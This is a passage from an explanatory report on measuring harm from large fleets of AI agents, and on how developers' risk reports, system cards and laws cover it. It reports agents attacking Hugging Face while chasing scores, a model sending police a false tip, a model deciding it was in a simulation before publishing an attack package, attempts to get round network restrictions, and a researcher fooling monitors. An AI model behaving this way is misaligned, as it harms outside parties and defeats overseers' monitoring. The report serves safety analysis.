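Prize competitions have the same limitation. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) invited the public to submit examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, and gave awards to nine of the 295 submissions. This 3% award rate reflects how demanding the judges were and doesn't measure how often agents misbehave.

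### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened on 28 January 2026, gives outsiders an unusually good view of how agents with different owners interact. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Researchers can download the posts and calculate what share are harmful, which they can't do with METR's collection because it lacks a denominator.

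*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) covers 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. An AI classifier marked 18.28% of them as harmful, but about 70% of those were in the "manipulative" category, which included flattery and appeals to fear. The classifier and the human reviewers disagreed most often about this category, and the researchers warn that it may be too broad. The figure for explicitly malicious posts, 1.48%, is more reliable because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed them. These posts included attempts to steal login details and to get agents to run commands on their owners' machines.

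The posts also came in bursts. Two spam campaigns peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute, compared with an average of about nine a minute over the whole period. An agent that read Moltbook during a burst would have seen very different content from one that read it an hour later.

The share of posts that are malicious doesn't measure how many agents obeyed them. Counting those agents would require records from their own machines. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not find a very successful self-spreading message on Moltbook, which suggests that exposure was much more common than infection.

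Even the number of agents on Moltbook is uncertain. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, and a screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows more than 2.8 million. But only about 39,500 accounts wrote the posts that 10a Labs studied. The 3,378 malicious posts amount to about one for every 12 of those accounts, or one for every 440 agents if Moltbook's early claim of 1.5 million agents was right. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled those 1.5 million agents, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026).

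### Who wrote the posts?

People could post through agents' accounts or tell their agents what to write, so a strange post might be a person's joke rather than something an agent would do on its own. Li tried to distinguish human-directed posts from agents' own by when they appeared. Many agents' software activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time.

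Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour, the coefficient is 0.25. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The method couldn't classify the other roughly 46,000 agents in the data.

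Li also traced six phenomena that had spread widely, such as claims of consciousness and an invented religion, and found none that clearly began with an autonomous agent.

The main check on the method came from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and forced owners to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above the usual share. This fits Li's explanation, but it mainly shows which agents had attentive owners, who didn't necessarily write the posts. The outage can also distort the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of zero, but adding one 44-hour gap to ten four-hour gaps raises it to about 1.5, so analysts must exclude the outage gap.

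Two other signs of human influence, promotional wording and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts, had no significant association with the timing. Li takes this to mean that the measures capture different kinds of influence. The two signs therefore provide no support for the timing labels, which are best treated as a rough guide.

This uncertainty affects other findings about the site. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted each community's norms. If people directed many of the agents, some of that behaviour may have been human. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* assumes that no humans take part in the interactions, which seems hard to defend.

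10a Labs argues that the distinction doesn't matter for its findings, because a malicious instruction is dangerous whoever writes it. That is right for a company deciding whether to let its agents read Moltbook. But forecasting what agents will do by themselves would require the software to record whether a person or a schedule triggered each post.

### Missing reports, secrecy and privacy

Companies can only count the incidents they notice. During an automated test on 18 July 2026, an instance of Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic told the police in October. A July incident rate published in August would have left the tip out. A company can partly correct for such delays by checking how long after they happened its past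 incidents were discovered. If only half usually come to light within a month, it can roughly double the latest month's count.

Monitors also miss incidents. In a three-week test inside Anthropic, a METR researcher acted in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so a current model that reasons in writing would probably find this much harder.

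Comparing two sources of incident reports gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. If a monitor finds 60 wrongly refused refunds, customers complain about 40, and 20 are on both lists, the monitor caught half of the cases that customers reported. If it also caught half of all cases, there were about 120 in total, and 40 of them are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to find the same obvious cases.

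Outsiders often can't check the figures because the records are commercially valuable. Agent-hours, for example, would show competitors how much a company uses its models and for what. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. An Anthropic co-founder said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

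A company may also control what reviewers can publish about risk. Another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. One compromise would be to let an outside body see the incidents and agent-hours but publish only the rate of incidents per agent-hour.

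A full record of what agents read also creates a privacy problem, because it includes customers' bills, addresses and complaints. The company can replace names with random codes and still see when several incidents involved the same customer. It can also delete the text of ordinary conversations after a short time and keep only the counts, but it would then lose evidence about failures that take months to notice, like a false note in a customer's record.

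### Investigating after an incident

An investigation can explain why an incident happened even if nobody knows how often such incidents happen. METR proposed a procedure for these investigations on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, and independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them in depth.

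The investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether instances colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would work. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A stronger check would be to retrain a model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.

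The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered much less. It excluded OpenAI's planned remedies and OpenAI's own investigation process, according to the investigators' statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. Anthropic later gave METR an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate intrusions by Anthropic's models into outside organizations, which is closer to METR's proposal. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that such access was still voluntary in October 2026, and that companies had considerable control over what outsiders could see and publish.

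### Does live measurement endanger the public?

A staged release exposes some people to the hazard it is meant to measure, and many of them never agreed to take part. The Philadelphia police didn't know that the tip they received came from an AI test. Asking the telephone company's customers for consent would help, but it wouldn't protect a stranger whom an agent wrongly reports for fraud.

The usual argument for staged release is that without stages, everyone would face the hazard at once. If a flaw makes each agent lose £400 a day and takes three days to notice, ten agents lose £12,000 and 1,000 lose £1.2 million. This is a good reason to stage a release that would happen anyway, but a poor reason to release agents whose dangers the company could have found in a simulation. The argument is also weaker for hazards that arise only when many agents interact, because the early stages may only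 postpone the harm.

The company can reduce the exposure further by starting in shadow mode. The agents read real requests and propose actions, but human clerks decide what to do, so a bad proposal harms nobody. This measures the agents' mistakes on real requests. It can't show how customers would react to the agents' decisions, or how the agents would respond to each other's changes, because none of the proposals takes effect.

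When the agents start to act on their own, the company can limit the damage by giving them a separate refund account holding only a few thousand pounds, and by requiring approval for anything it couldn't reverse. Counting failures is a reasonable way to learn about mistaken refunds. But if a single failure could kill someone, the company would need strong evidence from other sources before the first stage, because it can count failures only after the harm has happened.

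## What do developers and regulators test today?

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, reporting the tests they ran before release. Some cards now include tests of several agents working together, but these mostly measure how well the group does its job. Legal duties for the most capable systems also apply to the model rather than to the fleet of instances running it.

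### What system cards report about groups

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two ways to organize a group of agents. In the first, a team of five or ten agents all see the whole task, work at the same time and message each other. In the second, a lead agent decides how many helpers to start, and each helper sees only the instructions the lead gives it.

Anthropic tried both arrangements on BrowseComp, where agents look for facts that are hard to find on the web, and on ProgramBench, where they rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. The table shows some of the results, along with other tests that involve long runs or a large volume of use.

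| Test | Fleet condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ten instances of Opus 5 search the web | Several agents | 93.6% correct, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent |
| Anthropic: five instances of Opus 5 rebuild programs | Several agents | Reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time one agent needed |
| Anthropic: monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company | Volume | Attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions |
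| OpenAI: limited internal use of a long-running model | Long runs | Failures that the existing tests had missed |
| OpenAI: simulated ChatGPT conversations before a release | Volume | Forecast failure rates wrong by a median factor of 1.5 |

The results for groups of agents cover accuracy, speed and cost. Anthropic scanned the web searches for leaked answers and counted any it found as incorrect. This prevents leaks from inflating the score, but it doesn't measure how the agents treated each other or anyone else.

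Testers could use the same arrangements for safety tests. They could give a lead agent a harmful job to divide among helpers, as the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude, and count how often a helper notices the harm and refuses.

Developers still seem to rarely measure how groups of AI instances are inclined to behave, a complaint that Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, made in August 2026. He wrote that system cards contained only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation, the basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card and Vending-Bench Arena. His count was slightly too low, because the Opus 4.5 card already had a multi-agent search benchmark, according to *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025). The Opus 5.5 card has since compared groups of different sizes. The published results from both additions are also about how well groups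 work.

The monitoring figure is more useful for judging a fleet because it comes from real work and gives attempts as a share of completions. A rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 attempts per million completions. According to Anthropic, the model made these attempts to finish the user's task, for example by getting round a network restriction, and not to pursue a goal of its own.

### Anthropic's August risk report

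Anthropic also publishes a regular Risk Report covering all its models. Among the dangers it assesses is misalignment, roughly meaning that a model acts on reasoning that an informed person would find clearly unethical or objectionable. In the Opus 5 card of 24 July, Anthropic rated this risk "very low". Three weeks later it raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic gave the same rating for the same reason in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

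As the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. Pervasive misalignment affects a wide range of inputs, so it should show up in testing. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions so narrow that testers could plausibly miss them. For example, an agent might behave well except when it reads one particular file. If 3,000 agents read that file on the same morning, they could all misbehave.

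For each type of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic mostly rates these factors in words such as "low", but an example with invented numbers can show where correlation matters.

Suppose each of 3,000 agents has a 1% chance per year of doing £1,000 of harm. If they misbehave at different times, staff can find the cause after the first few cases, and safeguards might prevent 90% of the harm. The expected loss is then 3,000 × 0.01 × £1,000 × 0.1, or £3,000 a year. If instead all the agents misbehave on the same morning, safeguards might prevent only 10%, and the expected loss is 0.01 × £3,000,000 × 0.9, or £27,000 a year.

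Correlation also weakens Anthropic's argument about detection. The argument, as thezvi summarizes it, is that before a model succeeded at a harmful plan once, it would have to think about the plan so much that monitors would catch it at least once. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each of 50 independent attempts, they have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of catching at least one. But if all 50 attempts use the same disguise, which the monitors have a 10% chance of recognizing, the chance of catching any of them is only 10%.

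A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may be misled by whatever misled them. Anderson therefore wants monitors to run on a different model, ideally from a different family. He says most monitors already use a different model, but few use one from a different family.

### Does the report underrate correlated failure?

Anderson finds the August report thoughtful and its view of present risk broadly reasonable. But he believes it underestimates very widespread correlated failures where they would do the most harm, and he expects many of its arguments to fail as models become more capable and train more in groups.

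In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk was small, partly because it found "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in current models. However, a fleet can do harm without a consistent harmful goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get better scores, and they were all in the same situation.

In April, Anthropic examined what limits the spread of context-dependent misalignment as part of its risk assessment for Mythos Preview. There is disagreement about how much protection those limits provide.

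thezvi has a more basic objection to the distinction. The context that triggers misbehaviour could be the model's own confidence that nobody is testing it. Nearly every instance in ordinary use would then meet the condition, and hardly any instance in a test would. Monitored use inside the company could reveal some of this, and thezvi agrees that such use is valuable, but only if the monitoring works.

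Anthropic's recent record gives some reason to doubt that it detects incidents promptly. According to a letter to the company from US Representative Casar's office, one break-in during a cyber evaluation in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It found three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts, but missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for at least six months. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

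These were evaluation runs, so they are weaker evidence about how well Anthropic monitors its everyday work. But one of them shows how a context could mislead many instances. According to the letter, Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Any other instance in the same faulty test would have had the same reasons to believe this.

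The Risk Report also leaves out fleet-level hazards in which no instance is misaligned. It treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation by a model, and total risk as the sum of the harm from misaligned computations. When each of the telephone company's agents holds two engineer appointments for every customer, no agent reasons in an objectionable way, so the report wouldn't count the delay to other customers. That limit is sensible for a report on catastrophic misalignment, but it means that a "low" rating covers only part of the harm a large fleet could cause.

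### Arguing that a system is safe

A developer can also take responsibility for showing that a system is safe before going ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

OpenAI moved towards this standard for training in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer so it could use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

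Small runs are a good way to find flaws that an agent shows on its own. They are weaker evidence about a large run if the danger depends on how many agents interact, as it did on the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack. A convincing safety case for a fleet would therefore have to specify how many instances run at once, what they share, whom they can contact and how long they run. If the developer later changed any of these, it would need to check whether the safety case still held.

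OpenAI also now stops a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This is an improvement on June, when staff let a flagged run continue, but the 100 agents in the purchasing test, each acting once every five seconds, would carry out 36,000 actions in 30 minutes.

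### What the law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act place binding duties on developers of the most capable models. Developers can show that they comply with the EU act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most serious risks, includes practices beyond current legal requirements. A company can usually rewrite such a policy itself, and thezvi expects that if a model crosses one of its developer's risk thresholds in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

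OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the California law and the EU act. It covers "frontier models" as California defines them and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the EU act. Both terms refer to models rather than groups of instances. A developer can still consider large numbers of agents when it assesses the model they run on, but it could also do a thorough assessment without ever running two instances together.

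The framework applies to covered models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases to models it uses only internally, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. Rules that covered only released models would have missed the most serious fleet incident so far, the Hugging Face attack, because nearly all the agents in it ran on an unreleased model.

### Should fleet tests be compulsory?

The best argument for a legal duty to measure harm from groups of agents is that developers already run such groups and publish mainly the flattering results. They have the computers, messaging tools and transcripts, so measuring harm in the same runs would add fairly little work. Outsiders usually can't do it because they lack access to unreleased models and records of internal use.

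Outside review also seems to improve the developer's own work. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing material for METR. Yet such reviews remain largely voluntary. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report but did not.

The main argument against requiring developers to test fleets now is that the methods are immature. Whether a fleet passes can depend on its size and on how realistic the simulation is. If the law fixed one test and one pass mark, developers would learn what the test measured and might train their models to pass it. The public and the regulator could then have more confidence in a fleet that was no safer than before.

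Cost is a weaker objection for large developers than for their customers. At £5 per agent, as in the purchasing example, showing that a fleet of 100 has less than a 1% chance of collapse would cost about £150,000. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but a chain of hardware shops might not be able to, especially if it had to repeat the test after every update. The same test for a fleet of 10,000 agents would cost £15 million.

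These objections apply much more to requiring developers to pass fleet tests than to requiring them to run the tests and publish the results. A regulator could require the largest developers to run a few fleet tests of each major model and report the number of agents, what the agents shared, the number of runs and the harm the agents did. Other researchers could then find out which tests predict real incidents before any developer had to pass one.

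### When agents belong to different companies

A duty on developers would still leave some hazards that no one is clearly responsible for. Suppose a bank's agents freeze an account when several refunds arrive in quick succession, and a telephone company's agents resend any refund that fails to go through. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they could lock thousands of customers out of their accounts. The telephone company's tests would miss this if its simulated bank accepted every payment, and the bank's tests would miss it if its simulated companies paid each refund only once.

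Two developers may have supplied the models, but neither chose the refund rules or the number of agents, so it would make little sense to hold them responsible for the whole failure. They could reasonably be held responsible for what they control, such as whether their models keep repeating an action that has stopped working. Developers can also test their models together with competitors' models, as Vending-Bench Arena does.

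The bank and the telephone company control the permissions, the number of agents and the limits on repeated payments, so they should bear most of the responsibility for testing them. A shared trial with dummy accounts would have revealed the loop quickly. Such a trial is practical for two companies that exchange thousands of payments a day, but not for every pair of companies whose agents might someday interact.

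For those encounters, the more realistic duty is to keep records that investigators can combine afterwards. The telephone company's records would show a series of failed refunds, and the bank's a series of suspicious payments. An investigator would need both sets, with accurate times and a common reference number for each payment, to see that each fleet's actions were triggering the other's.
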